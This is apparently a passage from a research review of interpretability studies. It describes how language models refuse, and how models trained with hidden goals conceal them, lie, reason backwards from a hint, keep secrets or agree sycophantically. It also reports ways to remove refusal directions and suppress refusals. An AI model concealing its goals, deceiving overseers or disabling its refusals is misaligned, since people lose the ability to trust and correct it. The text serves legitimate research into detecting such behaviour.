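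Two sets of refusal neurons can overlap very little even when the prompts are the same. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two attribution methods to pick the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal, in the same models and for the same kinds of request. The two sets had a Jaccard similarity (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) of only 3–6%, compared with about 0.5% for random selections. Editing either set could make a model refuse. The paper concludes that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different small sets of neurons can produce it. An overlap of 5% between the graphs of two refusals is therefore weak evidence that the refusals have different causes.

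One remedy is to match features by what they do across prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, recorded which words activated each feature on a few short probe prompts. One feature seemed to respond to the word "is" on the original prompt, but on the probes its activation peaked at several different words, each just before "capital", so its role was to promote "capital". Birardi and Paulo then grouped features that had the same role and name.

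Researchers tested the feature groups in Gemma-2-2B by turning down the features for one answer, turning up those for another, and letting attention change in response. For the capitals of US states, this produced the intended new answer in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen for their influence. For painters' first names, the groups worked in only 18.9% of swaps. All of these prompts concern factual recall. None of the method's four roles is for features that mainly suppress something, so the method would need another role before researchers could use it to match inhibitors across refusals.

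### Families of circuits for one task

The clearest comparison of circuits across prompts uses the task from the previous section, in which a model chooses between two names. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, ICML 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly.

Their method, ACC++, runs the original model once and needs no transcoders. For each attention head that attends to a given word, it splits the head's input into pieces, each of which is what one earlier component wrote along one direction that the head reads. The method then removes the pieces, most important first, until the head's attention to the word falls below a threshold. The researchers call the removed pieces signals and use them as the circuit's edges. A signal counts if it raises the chosen word's score or lowers a competing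 word's score, so the method can find some of the suppression through attention that attribution graphs leave out.

Franco and colleagues used prompts with 15 different wordings. In some prompts, the right answer was the first name in the sentence ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to"), and in others it was the second ("John and Mary ... John gave a drink to"). The researchers then sorted the circuits by how many edges they shared.

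The circuits fell into families that depended on the model. In GPT-2 small there were two families, one for each order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M there were many smaller families, which matched groups of wordings.

The two families in GPT-2 use many of the same parts in different ways. Both rely on the same Name Mover head, which copies the answer, but the signals that direct its attention point in partly opposite directions. When the answer is the second name, four heads mark that name as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the end of the sentence, which draws the Name Mover's attention to the answer and away from the repeated name. When the answer comes first, it can't be the second item in a pair, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

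A researcher who traced only the second kind of sentence might conclude that the model rules out the repeated name by marking the other name as second. That conclusion would be wrong for half the prompts, and checking which heads were involved wouldn't reveal the mistake. Shared heads can therefore make two mechanisms look more alike than they are, while feature splitting has the opposite effect.

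The same pattern appeared in the multilingual model mGPT, where circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits, although the correlation of 0.83 is based on only six pairs of languages.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the families. A language model wrote and judged the descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% in Gemma-2-2B passed a statistical test for having a meaningful description. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, which is the part of a refusal circuit that transcoders show best.

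Circuits for recognising a concept may be more stable. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models build the information that a simple classifier needs to detect a concept such as toxicity. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs shared a core but differed outside it. Toxicity and sentiment were among the most consistent concepts. The most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, but they could still be absent from most graphs. If a random feature appeared in 1% of graphs, a core feature would appear in only 6–21%.

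### One refusal traced in detail

Published traces come from a selected set of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their case studies as a biased sample. Automated searches are selective too. Patel and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, looked at the ten that passed the filter, and found two interesting. A mechanism could therefore be common among prompts with readable graphs and rare elsewhere.

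The most detailed trace of an ordinary refusal is of Haiku declining to write an advertisement about cleaning with a combination of two household products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will advertise either product alone. Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal back from its first word, "I".

The main path is excitatory. Features for the two products activate features for the danger of mixing them, which activate "harmful request" features. These activate features for refusing, which promote "I".

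The graph also contains an inhibitory branch, in which a group of "warn the user" features receives negative edges from the features for the assistant's role and the refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training made the standard apology so strong that it suppresses a warning that would otherwise be appropriate.

They turned down three groups of features, one at a time:

| Group turned down | Effect inside the model | What Haiku wrote |
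|---|---|---|
| Danger of mixing the products | Refusal and warning features weakened | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Immediate refusal suppressed | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Human and assistant dialogue | Default refusal suppressed | An immediate warning |

In the first case, the warning came late because the researchers had changed only the prompt. Haiku could detect the danger again once its reply had named both products.

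The third intervention is the most relevant to inhibition. If the dialogue and refusal features suppress the warning, turning down the dialogue features should make Haiku write a warning, and it did. However, this could also happen with no inhibitory edge between the apology and the warning. If an apology is the most likely reply and a warning the second most likely, removing support for the apology makes the warning the most likely.

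The strength of the intervention adds to the doubt, as it did for familiar names. Lindsey and colleagues call these interventions ablations, but they set the features to −2 or −3 times their normal activation. At −2 times normal, only a third of the change in the dialogue features' contribution comes from removing their inhibition of the warning features. The rest is new support that the model never provides by itself. To test the inhibition, researchers could set the dialogue features to zero, once with the warning features free to respond and once with them held at their original activation. If Haiku wrote a warning in both runs, the release of the warning features wouldn't be necessary to explain the warning.

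Even if the edge is real, it doesn't affect whether Haiku objects to the request, because a warning and an apology are both objections. In the previous section, the refusal features also suppressed another way of refusing, through the negative edge onto "However". Refusal features may tend to suppress alternatives to the standard apology, but this pattern comes from only two prompts. The inhibition by which a familiar name stops Haiku from declining belongs to the separate circuit for questions it can't answer.

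Refusals that look alike can also have different causes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Haiku refused a disguised request for a different reason than it refused the same request made openly, although error nodes hid most of the cause.

The forum post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* looked at three borderline requests that the chat version of Gemma-2-2B answers normally. For each request, its researchers found features that could trigger a refusal and were specific to the request's subject. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, one of these features represented infectious disease. A list of causes from one prompt would therefore have been little use for the other two. The prompts could still share a mechanism later in the model, since many different dangers could activate the same general features.

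### Features that recur across 200 harmful prompts

To find such general features, Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for 200 varied requests from SORRY-Bench, a public dataset for testing whether models refuse. They ranked features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and they were also strongly connected to each other in the weights that don't depend on the prompt. The features' output vectors formed several weak clusters, so refusal seems to be more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

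Some features respond to a particular danger, such as hidden backdoors in software, mostly in ordinary text. They provide positive input to more general features, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a dialogue. The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate dangers during pretraining (its initial training on large amounts of text) and that later safety training connects them to the general features. This would explain why transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features.

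The analysis is good evidence that features recur across refusals and that the main links between them are excitatory. It doesn't test any inhibitory edge, because it involved no interventions across the 200 prompts. Its measures would also tend to miss inhibition, because influence ignores the sign of an edge and the TWERA scores used as weights are zero for any inhibitor that always switches its target off. A feature that suppresses refusal should be most active on requests that Haiku answers, but the dataset contains only harmful requests. Adding harmless requests on similar subjects could reveal such a feature.

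An average also can't separate a feature that matters a little everywhere from one that matters a lot on a few prompts. Friedman and Song deal with this when they pool graphs of differently worded versions of the same fact. If a feature has a score Φ(p) on each of m prompts, its pooled score is

(average of Φ(p)^ρ over the m prompts)^(1/ρ)

A ρ of 1/2 rewards features that recur on many prompts, while a ρ of 2 rewards features that are strong on any of them. For two made-up features and 200 prompts, the results would be:

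| Score on each prompt | Simple average | ρ = 1/2 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 on 20 prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 on all 200 prompts | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Ranking the SORRY-Bench features in both ways would separate general refusal features from those for particular dangers. Friedman and Song also discard any feature that an edit strengthens on some wordings and weakens on others. This removes noise, but in a study of inhibition it could also remove features whose role depends on the wording.

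### Combined graphs of responses to suicidal thoughts

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, studied how models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts, where refusing to engage can itself be unsafe. In one part of the study, they combined attribution graphs from 20 responses by three small open models. They drew graphs for up to ten distinctive words in each response, had a language model sort the features into about 20 concepts per model, and added up the signed edges between concepts.

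| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Individual features in at least two responses | 109 | 91 | 123 |
| Concepts in at least two responses | 20 of 20 | 19 of 21 | 20 of 20 |
| Edges between concepts | 1,008 | 911 | 1,301 |
| Edges in at least two responses | 136 (13%) | 221 (24%) | 485 (37%) |

Nearly every concept recurred, but most edges between concepts appeared in only one response. The language model tended to choose recurring concepts, which explains part of the difference. Still, a claim about suppression is about an edge, so finding the same two concepts on another prompt does not show that one suppresses the other there.

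Some of the combined edges are negative. In the Qwen graph, concepts related to suicide risk have a weak negative edge (−0.24) to a concept for offering support. Goel and colleagues call their combined graphs descriptive, not causal, and warn against causal readings, such as that recognising the risk makes the model less supportive. The Qwen graph is especially uncertain because no transcoders existed for the model that wrote the responses, so the researchers traced its words through another Qwen model. That second model's top prediction matched the traced word in only 38 of 70 graphs.

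Adding up signed edges across responses can also mislead, because opposite signs cancel. An edge of +2.0 in one response and −2.24 in another would total −0.24, although neither is weak. Reporting the total along with the number of responses where the edge is negative would show whether the suppression recurs.

### Tests on prompts held back from the search

A stronger way to compare prompts is to find a mechanism on one set and intervene on it in another. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) did this for refusal, testing the circuit on 64 harmful prompts not used to find it. The paper ranked about 261,000 connections inside a model and kept the 3,000 most important, or about 1%.

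| Condition | Held-out prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction removed at every layer | 6.3% |
| Refusal direction removed, but the 3,000 connections keep their normal values | 95.3% |
| The 3,000 connections ablated | 20.3% |

Here a refusal direction is a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers. Ablating three random sets of connections with a matching structure left a measure of refusal near its normal value, so refusal depends specifically on the selected connections. The circuit clearly carries over to new harmful prompts. But the experiment keeps or removes all 3,000 connections together, so a few inhibitory ones could be unimportant, or even have the wrong sign, without changing the result much.

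*SafeEvo* (2026) likewise found small refusal circuits that worked on harmful questions from a dataset not used in the search. Ablating these circuits made models more harmful, and the paper compared the effect with random ablations of the same size. It found such circuits even in models with no safety training. This seems to conflict with Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that later training connects specific dangers to general refusal features. Both may be true, because *SafeEvo* examined whole components, and a component could exist early on even if the features that activate it change later.

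The refusal direction also transfers between very different kinds of prompt. Goel and colleagues computed one from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. After they removed this direction, Phi-4-mini refused only 12% of new harmful requests instead of 95%, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 2% instead of 87%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Without the refusal direction, the models also almost never explicitly refused people disclosing suicidal thoughts. In Phi-4-mini, the rate fell from 20–31% to below 1%. The replies didn't become safer, and on posts from one online forum, the share of Phi-4-mini's replies with at least one flagged risk rose from 45% to 71%.

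Other results suggest that parts of refusal depend on the kind of harm. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a preliminary forum post, describes two nearly perpendicular refusal directions for two categories of harm in models with about 9 billion parameters. In one model in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, the neurons selected for hate and for crime had a Jaccard similarity of 0.445, and those selected for medical and for legal requests had a similarity of 0.287. The similarity between a category in one pair and a category in the other was at most 0.13. The paper predicts that a single edit based on both hate and crime would produce refusals in both categories, but leaves the test for later.

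These findings can all be true if a direction averaged over many kinds of harmful request contains the part they share, and each category adds its own part. An inhibitor should then work on many prompts if it acts on the shared part, but not if it acts on a part specific to one category. To tell which part an inhibitory edge acts on, researchers would need to test it separately in each category.

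Attribution graphs may miss much of what makes a model refuse one prompt and answer another. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) measured how closely each component's output lines up with the refusal direction. The MLPs generally pushed towards refusal by a similar amount on harmful and harmless prompts. Several attention heads pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts but had almost no effect or pushed the other way on harmless ones.

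The heads that push against refusal could be suppressing it on harmless requests. A graph could show the resulting negative edges, because it records what a head copies, but it couldn't show why the head attended to something different on a harmless prompt. The measurement also covers only the direction of each output. Ablating these heads on harmless prompts and counting new refusals would show whether the suppression changes how often the model refuses.

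### Suppressing refusal on many prompts

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about inhibition across prompts. It looks for features that suppress refusal features, then amplifies or weakens them. Amplifying these suppressors reliably turned off the refusal feature, and the model complied. On prompts the model was already answering, weakening the suppressors made the refusal feature more active but didn't reliably restore the refusal. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, setting a single refusal feature back to its value on the refused version of the same request restored the refusal on 27 of 182 prompts (14.8%).

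Turning the suppressors down is a more informative test of the inhibitory link than amplifying them, because it removes an effect they already have on that prompt, while amplifying them can make a minor effect look decisive. The rise in the refusal feature is therefore evidence that the suppression occurs on many prompts. This evidence is only moderate, because a direct link between two features nearly always passes such a test.

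The step from the refusal feature to an actual refusal holds up less well. The paper concludes that these features are necessary for refusal on the prompts where they are active, but not sufficient once the rest of the model's activity has changed. Suppose two features normally supply 2.0 each, a refusal needs a total of 3.0, and something has suppressed both features to zero. Restoring either one gives only 2.0, so the model still complies. Both inhibitory edges would be real, but restoring one feature at a time would not change the answer. The paper suggests that restoring a feature may also fail to produce a refusal because changing a single layer doesn't reach all the interactions between layers that set a feature's activation.

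The features themselves seem fairly stable. When the researchers repeated their search on a second set of harmful prompts, they found most of the same features.

Some refusal features activate only when researchers suppress others. Ablating one feature on a single prompt can therefore leave the refusal intact, because a backup feature takes over, and make the ablated feature seem unimportant. The ablated feature may even keep the backup inactive in the normal run, in which case a graph of that run would omit both the backup and the inhibitory edge onto it.

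Goel and colleagues tested suppression of refusal at the strength at which it naturally occurs. They gave models a response protocol written by clinicians, in most cases without the labels they had attached to each message, but with both on the forum posts. In Phi-4-mini this greatly reduced refusals and also lowered the model's activity along the refusal direction. The researchers then made the same average change directly. They subtracted it when the model had no protocol, and added it back when it did:

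| Phi-4-mini, forum posts | Refused | Refused after an equally large random change |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 35.3% | |
| No protocol, natural change subtracted | 15.2% | 32.8% |
| Protocol and labels | 1.7% | |
| Protocol and labels, natural change added back | 10.5% | 1.1% |

The researchers drew equal numbers of refused and answered posts, so these rates are higher than in ordinary use. Subtracting the change reproduced about 60% of the reduction in refusals, and adding it back undid about 26%. The protocol therefore works partly by lowering activity along this direction and partly in other ways.

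The result didn't replicate in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the change back restored no refusals, and random changes reduced explicit refusals on the forum posts almost as much as the real change did. Even in Phi-4-mini, the experiment shows that part of the prompt suppresses refusal, but not which features do it. Researchers could use a graph to find candidate features, then ablate them on the same posts.

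Instructions about answer format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studied a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused, telling it to reply with a single letter lowered the estimated probability of refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. Ablating the attention heads that promote the answer letters raised the probability of refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the letter-promoting heads restored refusal to a smaller extent.

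This shows that the same heads matter across a set of questions, but they might not inhibit refusal. Probabilities must add up to one, so weakening the answer letters makes every other reply more likely. If the refusal logits stayed the same, a rise in refusal probability from 0.0075 to 0.05 would require the ablation to remove about 86% of the competing replies' total weight (the sum of their exponentiated logits). That could happen if the letters had nearly all the probability to begin with. Measuring the refusal logits relative to the vocabulary average, before and after the ablation, would help separate inhibition from competition.

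## Deception and hidden goals: what has been traced, and on how many prompts

Deception should be a good place to look for inhibitory edges, because when a model represents the truth internally but writes something else, part of the model may have suppressed the truth. So far, researchers have mostly traced what produces misleading behaviour and have done very little tracing of what suppresses an honest answer.

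### A model trained to please flawed reward models

The most detailed case is a model that researchers deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how they asked other teams, who didn't know the goal, to investigate the model. Companies often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers so that the language model learns to produce high-scoring ones. Reward models have biases, meaning that they give high scores to some things people don't want.

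The model's hidden goal was to do whatever reward models wrongly favour. It was trained on invented documents about these biases, which described a fictional Oxford study, and then trained to act on most of the biases. Training also penalised it for mentioning them. The trained model acted even on biases it had not been trained to act on, for example by ending a poem with a verse about the task, so it had probably learned a general strategy.

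Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using the invented documents and other pretraining text but no dialogues. They found a feature for the reward models' biases and tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active on all 100 when they formatted these as a user's message to an assistant, but on only one without the formatting, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the formatted texts and in at most 3% of the unformatted ones.

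The representation of the goal therefore recurs on every dialogue they tried. But an active feature may have no effect, and they traced its effects on only three prompts:

| Prompt | Behaviour | Normally | With the bias features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a verse about the task | about 48% | about 12% |
| Name top law schools | Advises calling the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
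| Name top law schools | Advises voting | 56% | 0% |
| Name the best soup ingredient | Answers "Chocolate" | Yes | Answers "vegetables" |

In the graphs for the poem and law school prompts, features for dialogue activate the bias features. The bias features combine with features for poetry or law to activate features for adding something to a finished answer.

The law school result is the most convincing. The percentages come from 50 sampled replies, 49 of which originally contained one of the two pieces of advice. Inhibiting the bias features nearly eliminated both. If those features had supported only one, inhibiting them should have made the other more common, because the two compete for the same place in the reply.

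The model had practised the chocolate answer in training, as it had the advice to vote, but the bias features contribute little to it. Most of the support comes from features active in any recipe, such as those for herbs, which have positive edges directly to "chocolate". Training seems to have created a separate habit that depends little on the goal, so the same goal can act through different circuits on different prompts. A researcher who traced only the soup question would underestimate how much the goal matters elsewhere, and removing the bias features might leave the chocolate habit largely intact.

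Negatively steering features that contribute this weakly can still change the answer to "vegetables". Suppose the habit adds 6.0 to the logit for "chocolate", the bias features add 0.5, and the logit for "vegetables" is 5.8. Setting the bias features to zero would leave "chocolate" ahead at 6.0. Setting them to −2 times their normal activation would lower it to 5.0, and "vegetables" would win. The researchers used negative steering, so the change confirms that the features support "chocolate" but not that the answer normally depends on them.

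All the links described here are excitatory. The only inhibition in these experiments came from the researchers.

### What keeps the goal hidden

The graphs show why the model adds a verse or recommends chocolate, but not why it keeps its goal secret. None of the three prompts includes a question about the goal, so if the model suppresses disclosure, the graphs don't show how.

The bias features were active in every dialogue tested, and are probably also active when a user asks about the model's motives. Training may have created inhibitory edges onto features that would lead the model to mention the biases. Or it may only have strengthened a standard denial, making it more likely than disclosure without suppressing disclosure. A single graph of a denial might not distinguish the two, because any disclosure features would probably be inactive and so missing from the graph.

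Researchers could find out using an open copy of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then trained it in a separate final stage to conceal the goal. An automated interviewer could get the model to mention the biases before this stage, but almost never afterward. The concealment also extended to kinds of questioning not used in that stage, such as having the model write the user's next message.

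Researchers could trace the same question in the model before and after the final stage. Features active only in the earlier model may be the ones that concealment suppresses. Ablating possible inhibitors in the later model would then show whether those features had been suppressed or had only lost the inputs that activated them. This would first require transcoders for a 70-billion-parameter model, five times as large as the largest model the open circuit-tracing library covers.

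Sheshadri and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that is active when the copy applies several different biases, including unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. It is also active on the invented documents, which suggests that these behaviours share a representation. However, they identified the feature only by its activations, which don't show that it causes the behaviours. The feature is also active on chemistry and other technical text.

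Denials leave traces inside a model, but how clear they are depends on the conversation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to test eight models with hidden goals. The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. For a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose, the AUROC was 0.63 when the conversation contained only the question about its goal. It rose to 0.93 when the model had just answered a maths problem badly. The score rose for all eight models.

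A probe can't show what suppresses an honest answer. But the result suggests that researchers tracing a denial may find more if they start from a conversation in which the model has just acted on its goal.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A model can also mislead people about how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, as though Haiku had calculated it. The graph shows that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5.

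The researchers call this motivated reasoning. When they turned down the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. Turning down any group of features in the circuit also weakened the groups after it, which fits a chain of excitatory links.

When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it always got the right answer, despite some second-guessing. The mechanism therefore predicted what Haiku would do on prompts that the researchers hadn't traced. The test was still narrow, because they changed only the number in the hint and judged the result by what Haiku wrote.

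The graph doesn't show why Haiku relied on the hint at all, probably because that depends on where Haiku attends. It also can't show whether a hint suppresses the right answer, because Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine, so there was no right answer to suppress. A better test would use a problem that Haiku solves correctly by itself but gets wrong when the user suggests another answer. Researchers could then look for negative edges from the hint features to the features for the correct answer.

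### Graphs of faulty and unfaithful reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that the graphs of bad reasoning share. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they drew a graph for each reasoning step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote and summarised it with statistics, such as how many features were active, how much influence they had and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

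They tested three kinds of problem: logical expressions, arithmetic, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is guessing:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
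| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

When trained and tested on the same kind of problem, the classifier beat every method that didn't use graphs. It transferred poorly between kinds of problem, and in two cases did worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds mostly solved this. One classifier can therefore learn several patterns of error, but no single pattern seems to mark wrong steps in every kind of problem. Even the best result is too weak for routine use, because a classifier set to catch 95% of the arithmetic errors would also flag 37% of the correct steps.

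Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct individual mistakes. In one, the model multiplied before finishing an addition inside brackets. When they set one multiplication feature to zero, the model added first and reached the right answer. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. They ran their analysis on a replacement model, so the original might respond differently.

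Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, looked for unfaithful reasoning, where the written steps don't match how the model reached its answer. They traced circuits for a few informative words in each sentence and used neural networks to compare the circuits with the model's representation of the written sentences. They treated a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness.

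The method was right 69% of the time on logic questions and 77–78% of the time on questions about facts, maths and biology. A language model that judged only the written text was right between 53% and 74% of the time. Detectors were also tested on subjects they weren't trained on, using F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. A detector trained on biology questions scored slightly higher on logic than one trained on logic. But when the training or test subject was maths, F1 was usually less than half that of a detector trained on the test subject.

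The ground-truth labels came from people who read the reasoning and looked for signs that it was unfaithful, such as a justification invented after the answer. They couldn't see the model's internal process, so the detector may have partly learned what unfaithful reasoning looks like to a reader.

Neither study provides much evidence about inhibition. Zhao and colleagues used influence scores that ignore the sign of each edge, and Shen and colleagues compressed each circuit into a list of numbers before comparing it with the text. A detector could perform well without showing whether any feature suppressed another.

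Deception also differs from faulty or unfaithful reasoning. A model that multiplies too early makes a mistake, and one that invents a justification misdescribes how it got its answer, though the answer may still be correct. A deceptive model gives someone a false impression about something it represents correctly. Its reasoning may contain no errors, so a detector for mistakes may not detect lies.

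### Keeping a secret on instruction

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) comes closest to tracing a transcoder circuit for deception. It tested many prompts but defined deception broadly. Lim, Leow and Chia gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They counted any reply that didn't reveal the word as deceptive, so an open refusal would count, although most people would say the model was following instructions.

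They traced graphs by hand from words such as "hidden" and "private", and collected 112 features that could change whether the model revealed the secret. The ten most common were active in 55% to 95% of 100 prompts. The researchers then steered these ten together:

| Steering | Effect on prompts where the model hid the word | Effect on prompts where it revealed the word |
|---|---|---|
| −4 times normal | Revealed in all | No change |
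| 6 times normal | Revealed in 50% | Hidden in 21% |

Strengthening features for secrecy made the model reveal the secret in half of the cases where it had kept it, which is the opposite of the expected effect. Steering at this strength probably disrupted the model in other ways too, so the perfect result for negative steering is harder to interpret.

Two of the features, for obscuring information and for confidentiality, had the most connections to the others. Steering these two to −4 times normal made the model reveal the word every time, compared with an average of 46% for other pairs from the top ten. This control is fairly demanding because the other pairs also came from the features linked to secrecy. But Lim and colleagues tested the features on the same 100 prompts they had used to choose them, so the result doesn't show how well the circuit works on new prompts or on other kinds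 of deception.

The ten features are connected by positive edges, which explains how secrecy features strengthen one another. The researchers looked for edges leading into these features, but an inhibitory edge would more likely run from a secrecy feature to the logit of the secret word. Tracing that logit directly would be a simple next step, although the open library may omit it by default because the word is so unlikely.

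Outputs already suggest that models suppress secrets. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) told models to keep a number private and counted how often that number appeared among the numbers they wrote. For a secret with N digits, the paper defines

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is how often the model writes the secret and 10⁻ᴺ is how often it would appear by chance. If the secret has two digits and makes up 0.2% of a model's two-digit numbers instead of 1%, the suppression is 0.8.

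If the secret number had no effect on a model's output, the model would write it about as often as any other number. Writing it less often means that the secret affects its own probability, as one would expect from an inhibitory link between the number's representation and its logit. The avoidance can reveal the secret, because a program can identify the missing number from enough outputs. In some models, stronger instructions to protect the number made it easier to recover. The paper measured only outputs, so the link inside the model could run through a negative edge, an intermediate feature or attention.

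Models trained to keep one secret would also be good test cases. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced models that play a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a word they must never say. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) later studied such models and found autoencoder features related to the secret that were active even though the model never stated it. The signal was clearest on the tokens that mark the assistant's turn. Because researchers know the secret word, they know which logit to trace. They could ablate features with negative edges to that logit and check whether the model starts to say the word.

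### Lying without an instruction

Lies told to achieve a goal are the more serious safety concern, and features labelled "deception" have been a poor guide to them. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) placed models near the end of a game in which a player with a secret role can win by lying about it. All 38 models lied at least once, although the researchers ran as few as two trials on some.

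Researchers checked autoencoder features whose automatically written labels mentioned deception, falsehoods or manipulation. In a Gemma model, most of these features were inactive when the model lied, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they steered more than 100 deception-related features in both directions, and none stopped the model from lying about its role. Turning down a feature for bananas with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The deception labels might be wrong, or lying might depend on many features together. Either way, researchers can't find the circuit for a lie just by searching for features whose labels mention deception.

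An active deception feature may also have nothing to do with the cause of a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Deception features were active, so the researchers suspected that the model had misreported the result on purpose. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and attended to that answer more than to the tool's output.

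The deception features were active only after the model had written the wrong result, so they couldn't have caused it. They probably reflected that the report was false. The graph covers a single episode, in which two positive influences competed to determine the next word. Still, it shows how an attribution graph can correct a conclusion drawn from feature labels.

### What carries over between kinds of lying

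Studies of directions in the residual stream give better evidence of transfer than studies of single features. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with lies it told because the situation gave it a reason to. The directions for the two kinds of lie overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for making up information and 0.44 for leaving it out, compared with 0.01 by chance.

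Luikham then subtracted each direction while the model wrote its replies. A language model rated how deceptive the replies were from 0 to 100:

| Kind of deception | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, made-up information | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed, information left out | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Spontaneous, made-up information | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
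| Spontaneous, information left out | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |

Each direction reduced both kinds of deception, but the one from instructed lies transferred better. Among classifiers, however, those trained on spontaneous lies transferred better. The direction that best detects a lie may therefore not be the best one for preventing it. Random directions also made 35% of the spontaneous replies that contained made-up information honest, compared with 86–97% for the real directions.

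These results suggest that different kinds of lying share some of their mechanism. But subtracting a direction removes support for lying without showing which features suppressed the truthful answer.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) comes closest to showing an inhibitory mechanism that works on many prompts. It studied sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they write to the residual stream when a user's opinion is right or wrong, and did the same for true and false statements with no user opinion. The two sets of prompts had no content in common. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models from five companies, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

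Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma raised its sycophancy rate from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts (69% to 70%), so these heads normally reduce agreement with false beliefs. Many of them also matter when a model is told to lie. In seven models, 25% to 74% of the top heads for instructed lying were also top heads for sycophancy.

Pandey also measured the effects of individual connections between heads and from heads to the output. In Gemma, these effects correlated at 0.97 or higher between sycophancy, judging false statements and instructed lying. Correlations were similar in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. This is much stronger evidence of a shared circuit than finding the same heads for each task, though a few large excitatory effects could produce a high correlation even if the inhibitory ones didn't transfer.

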